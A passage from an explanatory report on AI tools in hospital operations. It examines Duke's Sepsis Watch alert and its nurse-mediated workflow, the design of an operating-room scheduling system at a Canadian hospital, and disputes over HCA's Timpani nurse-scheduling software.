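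Duke's clinicians thought the alert's accuracy was only part of the problem, and one physician told the team to "think beyond detection". In their experience, most failures happened after somebody had recognised sepsis. Patients often got some items of the bundle, but staff missed the ones due at three and six hours. Most of Sepsis Watch's features therefore track treatment. Once a doctor confirms sepsis, the software starts a timer and shows which steps remain. Developers working alone would probably have stopped at the prediction, since they could train and test that part on old records.

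In the records, 68% of sepsis cases began within 24 hours of the patient's arrival in the emergency department, which helped the team decide where to start. The project could have repeated the mistake of the heart attack alert, because its clinical leader worked in hospital medicine and the tool would mostly affect the emergency department. Two emergency doctors and the department's nursing director joined the team and worked closely on the design before launch.

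### A nurse between the model and the doctor

The clinicians proposed sending alerts to rapid response nurses, who normally rush to any patient in the hospital whose condition suddenly worsens. One of these nurses would use a tablet to monitor every emergency patient. If a patient seemed to be in danger, the nurse would call the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for that patient. The nurse could not diagnose or treat sepsis, so the doctor would decide whether the patient had it.

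Duke's kidney programme had also spared doctors from reading alerts, but it did so by paying for a new post, whereas the rapid response nurses had to combine Sepsis Watch with their existing duties. The Sepsis Watch plan dealt fairly well with two of the three conflicts of interest that Duke's developers later described, since emergency doctors had nothing to type and kept the final decision. It did less to benefit those doctors directly, because they would get more phone calls while the hospital got a better SEP-1 score.

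The team was careful to respect the doctors' autonomy. It avoided the phrase "code sepsis", which might have suggested that an outside team was taking over the patient's care, and never used the term "artificial intelligence" in its communications. One physician told Elish that many doctors associated such terms with "robot-based medicine". Avoiding the term was tactful, but it can't have helped staff understand what they were using. In later interviews, nurses and doctors said they knew too little about the model to judge it.

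Interface designers met the nurses repeatedly. The first version of the app had three lists of patients and a "snooze" that hid a patient for 12 hours, so a nurse might have missed a change in that patient. The second version removed the snooze and put every patient on one of four lists: Triage, Screened, Monitoring or Treatment. Patients who already met the sepsis definition had black cards, and those at high risk had red ones. The team had planned a dashboard for displaying predictions, but in response to the nurses' feedback, they made it a tool for organising the nurses' work.

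The changes continued after launch. Nurses had started keeping notes on a paper template next to the tablet, so an update in January 2019 lengthened the comment field from 80 to 200 characters. The update also marked doctors' orders for tests and medicines that nobody had yet carried out.

### Giving up interpretability

The model is a recurrent neural network, a kind of deep learning model that processes measurements in the order they were made. Every hour, it uses 86 variables, including vital signs, blood tests, medicines and past illnesses, to score each patient's risk of meeting the sepsis definition within four hours. Because tests happen at irregular times, the developers added a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a range of likely values for the times between tests.

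It is very hard to say why such a model gives a patient a high score. Clinical leaders cared most about positive predictive value and were willing to give up interpretability, meaning a person's ability to understand how a model reaches its output. Researchers disagree about how much explanation clinicians generally need, but sepsis is a favourable case for doing without it because sepsis has many causes and the recommended treatment is largely the same for all of them. Knowing the reason for a high score would therefore often not change what the doctor did.

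Bedoya and colleagues compared the model with alternatives on past admissions, allowing each method an average of three alarms an hour. These records averaged 17.9 sepsis cases a day. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Method | Cases caught early per day | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning model | 10.5 | 59% | 15% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 10.1 | 56% | 14% |
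| Cox regression (a statistical formula) | 9.5 | 53% | 13% |
| Logistic regression (a simpler formula) | 8.0 | 45% | 11% |
| Count of inflammation signs | 5.8 | 32% | 8% |
| NEWS, the basis of the earlier alert | 3.0 | 17% | 4% |

The new model caught more than three times as many cases as NEWS, but only about one more case a day than Cox regression, which is much easier to inspect. That gain could well be worth having for such a deadly disease. The version that Duke launched also left out the Gaussian process to save engineering work, which slightly reduced its performance. Clinical leaders therefore accepted a model that was harder to interpret in return for a modest improvement in prediction.

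The team gave clinicians evidence that the model worked instead of an explanation of how it worked. Hospital leaders and managers wanted statistics, but frontline clinicians found individual patients' cases more persuasive, so the team presented the model's successes and failures at staff meetings.

The Sepsis Watch team also worked with clinicians to design a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the format of a medicine label. The sheet describes what the model predicts, how it performed and when to use it. It warns that nobody has tested the model in intensive care, that a high score is not a diagnosis and that the model gives no reasons for its scores. It also tells hospitals to stop using the model if staff raise concerns about its use or its performance deteriorates. The published version dates from after the launch, since it mentions a licensing deal from July 2019. Nobody has reported whether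 staff used the sheet.

### How many phone calls a threshold creates

The team set the threshold for a red card at a score of 60%. At that threshold, one in five flagged patients developed sepsis (a positive predictive value of 20%), so a score of 60% did not mean a 60% chance of sepsis. The app showed most risk levels as colours, which made it harder for nurses to misread the score as a probability.

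Multiplying the number of cases by the sensitivity gives the number of correct calls. Dividing that by the positive predictive value gives the total:

daily calls = cases × sensitivity ÷ positive predictive value

In the following example only the 20% comes from Duke. The 13 daily cases, both sensitivities and the 40% are illustrative.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 50% |
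| Positive predictive value | 20% | 40% |
| Cases flagged, out of 13 | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Calls a day | 52 | about 16 |
| Calls about patients without sepsis | about 42 | about 10 |

A manager responsible for SEP-1 would probably prefer the lower threshold, because the higher one misses half the cases. The emergency doctors might notice many of those patients anyway and would prefer 16 interruptions to 52. The nurse, who has to prepare and make every call, would also prefer fewer calls. Lowering the threshold adds about nine calls for each extra case it finds. A patient with sepsis would want the hospital to make those calls, as long as the doctors still took each one seriously after getting so many.

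The Duke team started from what one nurse could handle and agreed on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour. Clinicians repeatedly reviewed patients' charts to help choose the alert threshold. Clinical leaders checked the threshold by reviewing 50 high-risk cases after a 72-hour delay, when it was clearer what had happened to the patients.

The actual numbers were much lower than the maximum. On an average day, about seven patients were at high risk and about 14 already met the sepsis definition. If those groups did not overlap, two thirds of the calls came from a fixed rule that the software checked every five minutes, and a third came from the deep learning model, which nobody could explain. At a positive predictive value of 20%, one or two of the seven high-risk patients would have developed sepsis.

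### Silent trial, launch and committee

The model ran on live data for a three-month silent period before the launch. Its first four users, clinicians who had helped to design it, were supposed to observe without interfering so that they wouldn't affect the test. But the team told clinical leaders to contact the staff treating a patient if they saw someone who needed immediate help.

The technical work took longer than anyone expected. Duke's $700 million electronic health record system could not run the model, and the project team needed six months of weekly calls with the vendor and Duke's IT department to find a way to connect the two. Staff spent about 8,000 hours on the whole project, roughly four people working full-time for a year, not counting the many students and trainees who contributed.

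Rapid response nurses and emergency doctors had rarely worked together. In the four weeks before launch, the team spent nearly 12 hours a week building relationships between them. The statisticians stayed in the background while doctors and nurses promoted the tool to their colleagues. Sepsis Watch went live at noon on November 5, 2018. The nurse on duty had helped to design it, and the emergency department's medical director had told the doctors to expect calls.

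A governance committee met every month during the pilot. It included leaders from emergency medicine, emergency nursing, hospital medicine, IT and the Duke institute. It reviewed cases in which diagnosis or treatment had failed, discussed staff complaints and approved every change to the tool. The committee agreed, for example, that the rapid response nurse should stop relying on a charge nurse to pass on messages about outstanding treatments and should phone the patient's own nurse directly.

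This gave clinicians influence after the launch, when many projects only offer them training. But most nurses and doctors could influence the committee only through their leaders or by submitting feedback. The published accounts mention no patient members. A separate board of senior researchers and the chief nursing officer monitored safety. The team also set targets in advance and discussed switching the tool off if it missed them.

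### The nurses who had to persuade doctors

Sandhu, Lin and colleagues interviewed eight rapid response nurses and seven emergency doctors between January and April 2019 for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (2020). The nurses liked the app and thought it was accurate. The doctors were less enthusiastic. They preferred a human caller to a pop-up, but still found the calls disruptive, especially when they contained no new information. Some thought the tool would be more useful to trainees or in smaller hospitals, because emergency doctors at a major hospital already think about sepsis all the time. But this attention does not seem to have been enough, since nearly half of the patients had not received all three steps in time before the launch.

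One doctor complained that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call an hour later. The objection was reasonable, because the call could be about the same suspicion that had prompted the doctor to order the test. A blood culture order was part of the label, and the model's inputs also included tests and treatments that doctors order when they suspect sepsis. The developers had included these inputs because they made the predictions more accurate.

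After the interviews, the team stopped requiring nurses to call about patients whose doctor had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment. This removed some of the least useful calls without changing the model or its threshold.

Giving up interpretability also made the calls harder. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that some doctors reacted with indifference or suspicion and asked why the tool had flagged a patient. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," said Sarro, one of the nurses. The clinical leaders had decided that doctors could manage without an explanation, which left the nurses to respond when doctors asked for one.

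The nurses found ways to make the calls go better. Some grouped several patients into one call, avoided phoning just before a shift change and asked whether it was a good time to talk. They also read the patient's full chart first so they could discuss the case and not just pass on a score. The designers had not planned this step, and it took time. Nurses also sometimes waited for more results before they felt confident enough to call. These delays used up some of the early warning the model was supposed to provide.

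Elish and her colleague Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied this labour for Data & Society, a research institute, and call it "repair work". In their view, a new AI system breaks existing relationships and habits, and somebody has to mend them before the system can work as intended. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which required them to challenge senior doctors' judgment without appearing to do so. Elish and Watkins argue that model builders get recognition for innovation, while the work of making the models usable remains hidden and undervalued.

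Sendak and colleagues, including Elish, describe the same habits more positively, as new expertise that developed because the team respected professional judgment. The interviews support both views. Nurses were proud of the role, and one preferred it to the physical work of the ward. They also had to win over doctors they had never met, and some doctors feared that ignoring a warning could lead to a malpractice suit. One nurse, who did not argue when a doctor dismissed the risk, said, "They are the physician." Four of the 15 people interviewed had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, so the sample may be somewhat favourable to it.

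The idea of repair work is useful because it includes effort that the threshold calculation leaves out. Each call takes preparation and diplomacy as well as a few minutes on the phone, and much of that effort goes into patients who turn out not to have sepsis. Two nurses had helped with the design, but their involvement did not show in advance how much persuasion the whole team would have to do.

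### Evidence from another hospital system, and from patients

The model also predicts sepsis well outside Duke. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits by 101,584 patients to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, in 2020 and 2021 (*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, 2025). The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, so the model was very good at ranking patients with sepsis above those without it.

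The AUPRC, which is roughly the average positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, ranged from 0.177 to 0.252. It is usually low when a condition is rare. Most flags at Summa would probably be false alarms, as they were at Duke. The study used past records, so it cannot show whether Summa's nurses would make the calls or its doctors would act on them.

Whether Sepsis Watch helps patients is still unknown. Duke registered a trial with completion of the sepsis bundle as its main outcome and deaths, intensive care use and length of stay as secondary outcomes. The trial ran from November 5, 2018 to July 5, 2019, according to BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, which reproduces the registration, lists the trial as complete with 32,003 patients enrolled but shows no results. More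 than seven years after the trial ended, Duke does not appear to have published the patient outcomes, and the Duke Institute for Health Innovation still describes its evaluation of clinical outcomes as "underway".

The institute says elsewhere that Duke has doubled its three-hour SEP-1 compliance since the launch, but it gives no study or figures. The claim cannot refer to the 51% of patients who got all three steps before the launch, since doubling that would give more than 100%. It may refer to the smaller sample of charts that Duke reports to CMS. Even if the claim is correct, compliance measures only whether patients got the treatment steps, and a hospital could double it while giving antibiotics to more people who did not need them. The trial's plan included a check for such overtreatment.

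At least one later publication overstates the evidence. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* says Sepsis Watch improved treatment, but the percentages it gives are Duke's figures from before the launch.

Even a full report of the trial would leave some doubt about the cause of any improvement. The team planned to compare a single group of patients with earlier patients, so other changes at the hospital could have affected the results. The team considered randomisation but thought that doctors and nurses who used the tool for some patients would also change how they treated the others.

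Another hospital system made a similar before-and-after comparison for a different deep learning model in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that completion of the sepsis bundle rose by 5.0 percentage points and in-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 points. Nurses said they had told the doctor about the model's warning in about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner.

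## Operating-room scheduling: clerks, nurses, managers and developers

At Duke, some of the nurses who would use Sepsis Watch helped design it. At a Canadian hospital that was developing an AI system to schedule surgery, neither the nurses nor the clerks who built the schedule had any part in the design. *A Quality of Mercy Is Not Trained* (Bhardwaj and Faraj, 2025), which calls the hospital Goodman University Hospital, compares how the designers imagined scheduling with how the clerks did it.

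The two researchers, from McGill University's management school, sat in on 23 meetings of clinicians, managers and developers, shadowed the scheduling clerks for 82 hours, and held 36 formal and 20 informal interviews. They also read 478 pages of internal documents, including the proposed priority rules. They were looking for "moments of knowing", occasions when an assumption in the design conflicted with everyday practice and somebody had to explain, defend or change it. Shadowing suits this purpose because much of what a clerk knows never gets into the hospital's records. It can't show whether one way of scheduling is better for patients than another, and the study has no figures on that.

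### How the clerks built the list

In most Canadian hospitals, surgeons decide whom to operate on and when, according to YFile, the news site of York University in Toronto. At Goodman, surgeons submitted a request for each patient, and clerks turned the requests into a workable schedule. One surgeon thought the clerks' work was simple: "They just fill the slots. We've already made the decisions."

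Clerks also had to interpret surgeons' requests, which were written in shorthand, and track down missing details needed for the booking. They looked for signs that a patient was not ready for surgery, such as a recent cancellation or a note from the team that prepares people for operations. They knew which surgeons overbooked, which finished early and which insisted on a certain order. When an operation was cancelled, they considered the burden on the patient, such as travel or childcare, before rebooking.

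The schedule kept changing after they made it. Equipment failed and anaesthetists were not always available. Goodman is also a trauma centre, so emergency patients could displace people who had waited months. An associate director described the daily choice as "you will have your surgery canceled, and you will have it today."

At one Brazilian hospital, staff often took more than two working days to build the operating-room schedule by hand in spreadsheets, with no guarantee that it served the hospital's policies as well as it could (*Integrated Framework for Long-term Elective Surgery Management under Uncertainty*, 2026).

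### What the system was for

Goodman's system was supposed to reduce "wasted" operating-room time. It would predict how long each operation would take, estimate the risk of an overrun, and rank patients by several priority rules applied in sequence. A local developer was building it with the hospital.

The designers got their picture of scheduling mainly from surgeons and the project's sponsors. Surgeons set the priority categories and named the factors that make an operation longer. Administrators determined the order of the waiting list. The design treated a patient's anxiety, readiness or difficulties at home as noise. The designers hoped that removing discretion would make scheduling consistent, transparent and efficient.

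But the design would take discretion away only from the clerks, who were not in the meetings to object. Surgeons would still choose each patient's priority category and the code for the operation, and the system would treat both as facts.

Bhardwaj and Faraj describe three points where the design clashed with practice. They report how each disagreement arose, but not how the hospital settled any of them.

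### The patient who chartered a plane

The hospital wanted to protect patients whose operations it had already cancelled once, so the developers wrote a rule that gave priority to any patient marked "Previously Cancelled", or PC. The system counted only cancellations on the day of surgery. If the hospital cancelled the night before, or earlier that week, the patient got no priority.

One clerk described a patient whom this rule failed: "He chartered a plane to come in and got canceled. He didn't get PC." Clerks could take such a loss into account when they rebooked someone, but the rule couldn't be applied that way because the system didn't record what patients lost when they were canceled.

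A cut-off at the day of surgery is easy to apply and makes some sense, because a patient who learns of the cancellation at the hospital has usually fasted, travelled and taken time off work. The developers could have set the cut-off earlier, at the night before or a week before. Each extension would protect more people like the man with the plane, but also more who had lost very little. A better rule would need someone, probably a clerk, to ask patients what they had lost through the cancellation and enter the answer.

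Hospital staff also disagree about how much an earlier delay should count. *Beyond clinical priority* (Fitzgerald and Wu, 2016) analyses a survey of 337 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and managers at 15 Australian and Dutch hospitals. Anaesthetists gave significantly less weight than the other three groups to a set of factors that included previous delays and how long the patient had been waiting on site. The survey covered unplanned surgery and took place in 2003 and 2004, so it is weak evidence about today's software. But it suggests that Goodman would have struggled to find a version of the rule that everyone considered fair.

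### A year's wait or a cancer

People in the design meetings disagreed about which patients should go first. Administrators gave the most weight to waiting time, which was a visible problem across the region. A nurse manager asked whether they wanted to start with a patient who had waited almost a year, "or do you want to put the cancer first?"

When software applies rules one after another, their order can determine who gets surgery. Suppose one patient has waited 50 weeks for a new hip and another has waited three weeks for cancer surgery. If waiting time comes first, the hip patient gets the slot. If urgency comes first, the cancer patient gets it, as will next month's cancer patients, and the hip patient could wait indefinitely. Clerks had dealt with such conflicts by negotiating and compromising over individual cases, well enough that their superiors had not noticed the conflict.

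Bhardwaj and Faraj treat turning this work into rules mostly as a loss. But this episode also counts somewhat in the project's favour, because it made administrators and clinicians openly discuss a choice they had been leaving to clerks. A hospital's leaders ought to decide how to weigh a year's wait against a tumour, and be accountable for that decision.

One possible compromise is a points score that combines urgency and waiting time. Somebody then has to decide how many weeks of waiting equal one step of urgency. New Zealand introduced a national scoring system for elective surgery. Doctors constructed the scores in different ways, and the effect of a score on who got surgery also varied, according to a literature review in the Health Services Preferential Access Inquiry's *Research and Expert Opinions* (2013), a volume of papers for a public inquiry in Alberta, Canada. A 2004 study concluded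 that New Zealand's system was neither transparent nor equitable.

Surgeons may disagree even about how urgent cancer surgery is. YFile reports that one surgeon at a large Canadian hospital told researchers that waiting 31 days instead of 21 for a cancer operation would not affect survival. Under Goodman's design, surgeons who disagree about urgency would all assign patients to the same set of priority categories.

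### Operations that always ran late

The developers trained a model on past operations to predict how long an operation would take. The label was the actual duration, and the main description of each operation was the code the surgeon had entered. Some surgeons chose a code that would get them the equipment they wanted but had a shorter average duration, perhaps because a shorter booking is easier to fit in. A clerk said that one surgeon always put down 2.5 hours for her operations, which never took less than 3.5.

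A clerk who knows this can leave extra time, but a model that relies on the code will treat two kinds of operation as one. If 80 operations under a code take 2.5 hours and another 20 take 3.75 hours, the average is 2.75 hours. The model would book 15 minutes too much for each of the shorter operations and an hour too little for each of the longer ones. Specialties at Goodman also measured duration differently. Some left out the time to prepare the room, and others left out the anaesthetic.

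This problem is easier to solve than the other two, because an operation does have a true duration. If the model were also given the surgeon's name, it could learn her habits much as the clerk had. Models in other hospitals already predict durations better than people do. *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take* (Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues, 2025) used records of 17,246 operations at three hospitals and found that surgeons underestimated durations by more than 18 minutes on average. The study's best model had almost no such bias. Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* reports that machine learning was 13% more accurate than human schedulers and that Duke had used its model for over 33,000 cases.

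A hospital can also try to improve the bookings directly. Researchers at a medical centre in Temple, Texas, found that schedules became more accurate when surgeons manipulated them less, according to Medical Xpress' *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024). For Goodman, that would have meant asking surgeons to change their behaviour, although the surgeons had described scheduling as a matter of making clerks follow instructions.

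### A full list and a list with a gap

Even with better predictions, someone still has to decide how full a schedule should be. In this invented example, one operating room is open from 8:00 to 16:00 and four patients are waiting. The times include cleaning the room. The frail patient is 84, has diabetes and lives four hours away.

| | Full list | List with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| First | Knee, 8:00–10:30 | Frail patient, 8:00–10:00 |
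| Second | Gallbladder, 10:30–12:30 | Knee, 10:00–12:30 |
| Third | Hernia, 12:30–14:00 | Gallbladder, 12:30–14:30 |
| Fourth | Frail patient, 14:00–16:00 | Nobody, 14:30–16:00 |
| Room time booked | 100% | 81% |

A scheduling program designed to avoid delays may put the least predictable operation last, where an overrun won't hold up another patient. A frail patient's operation may well be the least predictable.

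At 13:00, a patient arrives who needs a 90-minute operation that afternoon. If the list has the gap, this patient goes in at 14:30 and nobody else loses their slot. If the list is full, the urgent operation runs from 14:00 to 15:30, and the hospital sends the frail patient home after a day without food.

The following results are for a hospital that runs the same kind of list each day and gets an urgent patient like this on four days out of ten.

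| Over ten days | Full list | List with a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Planned operations completed | 36 | 30 |
| Urgent operations completed | 4 | 4 |
| Cancellations on the day | 4 | 0 |
| Room time used | 97.5% | 89% |

The full list gives six more people their operation but turns four away at the last minute. It is the better choice for anyone who thinks a cancellation does less than one and a half times as much harm as an extra operation does good. That view is reasonable, because the six people still waiting under the other plan may be in pain too. A clerk has to phone the four who are turned away, but the six would appear only as a longer waiting list, which the manager has to answer for. The balance also depends on the hospital. If urgent patients came on seven days out of ten, as they might at a trauma centre, the full list would allow three more operations but cause seven cancellations.

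An experienced clerk might find a third solution by booking all four patients, with the frail one first and the hernia patient last. If an urgent case comes in, the hernia patient, who lives ten minutes away, goes home and returns another day. The manager still gets as many operations as with the original full list, and each cancellation does less harm. However, if the frail patient's operation runs over, everyone else starts late. And if clerks always do this, patients who live nearby and do not complain will repeatedly lose their slots.

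The example also assumes that every operation takes exactly as long as planned. If a surgeon underestimates each of four operations by 18 minutes, the day ends 72 minutes late. The best model of Kwong and colleagues would remove nearly all of that bias, but its predictions were still too long or too short by 32 minutes on average. A full list based on unbiased predictions would therefore still run late on roughly half of all days. Similarly, the University of Waterloo's *Using AI to clear elective surgery backlog during COVID-19 pandemic* reports that many surgeons book the average time of their last ten cases, and that about half of the cases run over. Some hospitals cancel operations that would finish late.

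Newer software also plans for disruption. Researchers at Concordia University in Montreal (2026) believe their planning tool could reduce cancellations on the day of surgery and handle emergencies more smoothly. A hospital that uses such a tool still has to decide how bad a cancellation is compared with an empty operating room, and whether cancellations are worse for some patients than for others.

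### Mercy and favouritism

Bhardwaj and Faraj call what happened at Goodman "epistemic foreclosure", by which they mean that early decisions about what the system would represent ruled out some kinds of knowledge before anyone had properly considered them. In their view, clerks, nurses, surgeons and managers each know different things about scheduling, so it has no single correct answer that a model could learn. They think the interplay between these different views keeps scheduling "flexible, responsive, and just".

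Their observations support "flexible" and "responsive" well. The evidence for "just" is much weaker, since they did not compare which patients waited longer or whom the clerks helped. A clerk can make allowances for troubles she hears about, but she may never hear about those of a patient who speaks little English or French or does not like to make a fuss. The chartered plane could mean that the man came from a remote place without regular flights, or that he was rich.

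Canadian evidence on queue-jumping gives managers good reason to worry. The Alberta inquiry's literature review describes a 1998 Ontario survey of doctors and hospital chiefs about heart care. More than 80% of the doctors and 53% of the chiefs had been personally involved in managing a patient who got preferential access for reasons other than medical need, and 93% of respondents agreed that doctors and their families were more likely to get it. But some respondents counted patients who found the wait unbearably stressful, so the figures include some of the compassionate exceptions that Bhardwaj and Faraj want to protect. The review also found conflicting evidence on income. In one Ontario study, heart attack patients from richer neighbourhoods waited less for a scan of their arteries, while a study of 145,882 patients in three provinces found no link between social status and access to heart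 procedures.

The inquiry rejected claims that queue-jumping was widespread in Alberta, but it did hear about a private clinic that charged members $10,000 a year. The Red Deer Advocate's *Inquiry finds queue-jumping occurred in Alberta* reports that the clinic's patients got colon cancer screening at a public centre within weeks or months, while others waited three years. Staff at the centre testified that the booking system was so disorganised that they slotted the clinic's referrals in at random. The judge recommended a standardised system for referrals and bookings. This doesn't show that clerks at Goodman favoured anyone, but without records of their reasons it would be hard to tell whether they did.

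Surgeons' discretion needs at least as much scrutiny. For *Why do surgeons schedule their own surgeries?*, Johnston, Diamant and Quereshy (2019) interviewed eight surgeons and three administrative staff at a large Canadian hospital. A few of the surgeons kept closely to first come, first served, but most also followed personal and professional priorities. Some put a high value on teaching and research, which affected how many patients they operated on. Canadian surgeons are mostly independent contractors who earn a fee for each operation, and some said this gave them no incentive to coordinate with one another. One of them said, "No one would run a business like we run our operating room." Johnston and colleagues also cite a study in which doctors who interpreted scans out of turn took 13% longer and made no better diagnoses.

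Goodman's design would have kept this kind of discretion. If a surgeon exaggerated a patient's urgency, the system would apply the exaggerated category consistently, and the result would look neutral. The clerks could at least adjust for what they knew about each surgeon.

Formal rules can be unfair even when everybody follows them. Samorani's *Machine Learning and Racial Bias in Medical Appointment Scheduling* examines clinics that use machine learning to predict which patients will miss appointments, and put those patients into overbooked slots. This makes the clinic more efficient overall, but if most of the patients with a high predicted risk belong to one racial group, that group will wait longer.

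The Goodman study covers one hospital, and some of its findings may depend on the place. A hospital with few emergencies would cancel fewer operations, and salaried surgeons might have less reason to manipulate their bookings. The system was also still in development, so the developers may have corrected some of these faults later. Bhardwaj (2024), in *PhD Research Proposal Presentation*, outlined a study that might allow a comparison. It covers two specialty hospitals in one city that were adapting the same developer's early prototype, and Goodman is probably one of them. If the second hospital included its clerks and ended up with different rules, that would suggest the choice of participants mattered more than the technology. If both ended up with similar rules, the prototype would be a more likely cause.

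### Writing down the exceptions

Discretion can be open to scrutiny. Lynette Reid, who wrote an ethical analysis for the Alberta inquiry, gives the example of a group of cardiologists who meet to decide which patients should have bypass surgery first. They still use their judgment, but they have to justify it to one another, which leaves less room for favours than when one person controls the list. A busy surgical department would hardly have time to discuss every cancelled hernia operation this way, especially when it also has to fill nurses' shifts.

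Software can do part of the same job by recording exceptions. *Bridging Algorithms and Appointments* (Nova, Pruitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for orthopaedic surgery that recommends whether a patient should be operated on in a hospital or an outpatient surgery centre, and at which site. Its developers shadowed the staff who do this work and wrote the rules with schedulers, surgeons, managers and the people who handle insurance contracts. The tool ranks the possible sites, explains its ranking in plain language and points out missing data. Schedulers can override it through a set procedure, and managers see a summary of the overrides.

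At Goodman, a record like this might have shown that clerks kept making exceptions for patients whose operations the hospital had cancelled the night before, which would have been a good argument for changing the PC rule. It might also have shown whether doctors' relatives kept moving up the list. But Nova and colleagues describe a tool that was about to be introduced in stages, and they give no results for patients or staff. Choosing a site for an operation is also a narrower task than running a day's surgery at a trauma centre.

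Duke's emergency doctors disliked the heart attack alert partly because others could see when they had overridden it. Clerks have less standing than doctors, and a clerk who must enter her reason for overriding the rule, knowing her manager will read it, may decide it is safer to follow the rule and send the frail patient home.

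## Nurse scheduling at HCA Healthcare

HCA Healthcare, the largest private hospital operator in the United States, uses software called Timpani to plan its nurses' shifts. Timpani affects nurses' own hours, whereas the surgical system at Goodman would have taken discretion away from clerks. HCA launched Timpani at nine hospitals in 2023. El Financiero's *IA ‘esclaviza’ a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, reports that HCA says more than 130 of its roughly 190 hospitals now use it. HCA says its nurses helped design the tool, but some nurses complain that it ignores their requests.

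### How Timpani builds a schedule

HCA developed Timpani with Palantir, a data-analysis company that also works for the US military and immigration authorities. Machine learning predicts how many staff each unit will need, according to HCA's *Meet the Innovators* profile of Susan Patton, a nurse who worked on the tool. The *Meet the Innovators* article about HCA's data scientists says a "rules-based logic algorithm" then produces the schedule from these predictions, nurses' preferences and their "talent profiles", which record their skills and experience. The schedule covers 28 days, and HCA wants every shift to have a balance of new and experienced nurses.

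So nurses are probably complaining about the part of the system least like modern AI. People can read and change a rule, which they could not easily do with the neural network in Sepsis Watch. But HCA's articles list the factors that go into the schedule without giving their weights. A nurse whose request is refused cannot tell from the articles whether the reason was a colleague's request, a gap in cover or the cost of overtime.

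A manager reviews the schedule before it takes effect. At one hospital in Tennessee, staff worried about machine errors, and their director promised to check the schedules herself, according to HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025).

HCA says Timpani puts the right nurses in the right place, makes schedules fairer and saves managers time, though its estimates of the time saved vary. Ben Spears, who leads the product, said that making a schedule used to take 10 to 20 hours a month and now takes one, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules*. In *HCA Healthcare's strategic approach to scaling artificial intelligence*, HCA's chief transformation officer, Schlosser, gives a figure of two to three hours per cycle at one site.

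HCA's own articles about Timpani do not mention labour costs. But MEDITECH, which sells health record software, says Timpani produces a schedule that "balances costs, patient demand, and staff requests". In *AI at Scale* (2026), an interview by the health policy organisation KFF, Schlosser listed "Are we reducing cost?" as one of the questions HCA asks about its AI tools. Cost is therefore a documented objective, but these sources do not show that HCA built Timpani to employ fewer nurses.

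### Whose problem it was

HCA's team began in 2021 by asking clinicians what made it hardest to care for patients. Nursing leaders named staffing and scheduling as their biggest challenge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The ‘immediate value’ of AI at HCA*. One of the data scientists visited a hospital, where nursing leaders explained how long it took to make a schedule.

Nurses told HCA that staffing should prioritise the mix of experience and professional licences on a unit, and this became one of the aims of Timpani's schedules. Staff feedback also led to a mobile app where nurses can enter requests and pick up extra shifts. By these accounts, Timpani was at least partly co-designed, more so than most of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed.

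But Timpani has two groups of users, the managers who make schedules with it and the nurses who have to work those schedules. The hours saved go to the managers. A nurse may get a fairer share of weekends, or lose an informal arrangement that a manager had honoured for years. HCA's 2025 article quotes three hospital staff praising Timpani. One runs a department and another draws up schedules for a small unit, so only the third, a licensed practical nurse who called it convenient, seems to have no part in making schedules.

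Spears also wants Timpani to identify "outstanding colleagues" who take extra shifts or help on other units. HCA presents this as recognition, but a nurse who can't take extra shifts because she has small children may see it as a performance rating. In Germany, employee representatives would probably have a right of co-determination over such a feature.

### What nurses allege

*HCA nurses raise questions over AI-enabled scheduling tool* (Twenter, 2026), published on October 6, reported complaints from several HCA sites about staffing and ignored shift preferences. In November, nurses told the AI Now Institute that the software had made them work six shifts in a row, according to El Financiero. If those were 12-hour shifts, the nurses worked 72 hours in six days.

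National Nurses United, the country's largest nurses' union, goes further in *Union nurses to protest Palantir and HCA collaboration at Frist Gala* (2026). It alleges that Timpani has taken staffing decisions away from local managers and given them to a central office in Nashville, where HCA is based. WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports that HCA nurses planned a protest in Tampa for December 2 and claim the app is meant to cut staffing.

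| | HCA's account | Nurses' or union's account |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | HCA met 98% of requests for days off | The software ignores preferences and has imposed six shifts in a row |
| Final decision | A manager reviews each schedule | A central office has replaced local managers |
| Purpose | Better cover, fairer schedules and less work for managers | Cuts to staffing |
| Openness | Staff helped to design the tool and still give feedback | HCA refuses to tell the union how far its work with Palantir goes |

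Both sides agree that Timpani produces schedules automatically, that Palantir helped develop it and that HCA uses it widely. The other claims in the table come from people with an interest in the outcome.

The claims in the first row may be consistent with each other. Suppose a hospital has 300 nurses and each asks for four days off in a 28-day schedule. If the hospital meets 98% of the 1,200 requests, it still refuses 24. Across 130 hospitals of that size, there would be 3,120 refusals every four weeks, more than enough to account for complaints in a focus group or a news story. The measure also covers only days off. If a nurse asks for Sunday off and gets it, her request counts as met even if she has to work from Monday to Saturday.

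HCA calculated the 98% figure itself, and MEDITECH attributes it to the nine hospitals that used the tool first. Neither company says what percentage of requests managers met before they had the tool. If they were already meeting 97%, the 98% would show little improvement.

The accounts in the second row are harder to reconcile, but both could be partly true. A local manager might be free to swap one nurse for another while someone in Nashville sets the number of nurses the unit may schedule. In its accounts, HCA describes the review but doesn't say what the manager may change.

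### The AI Now report

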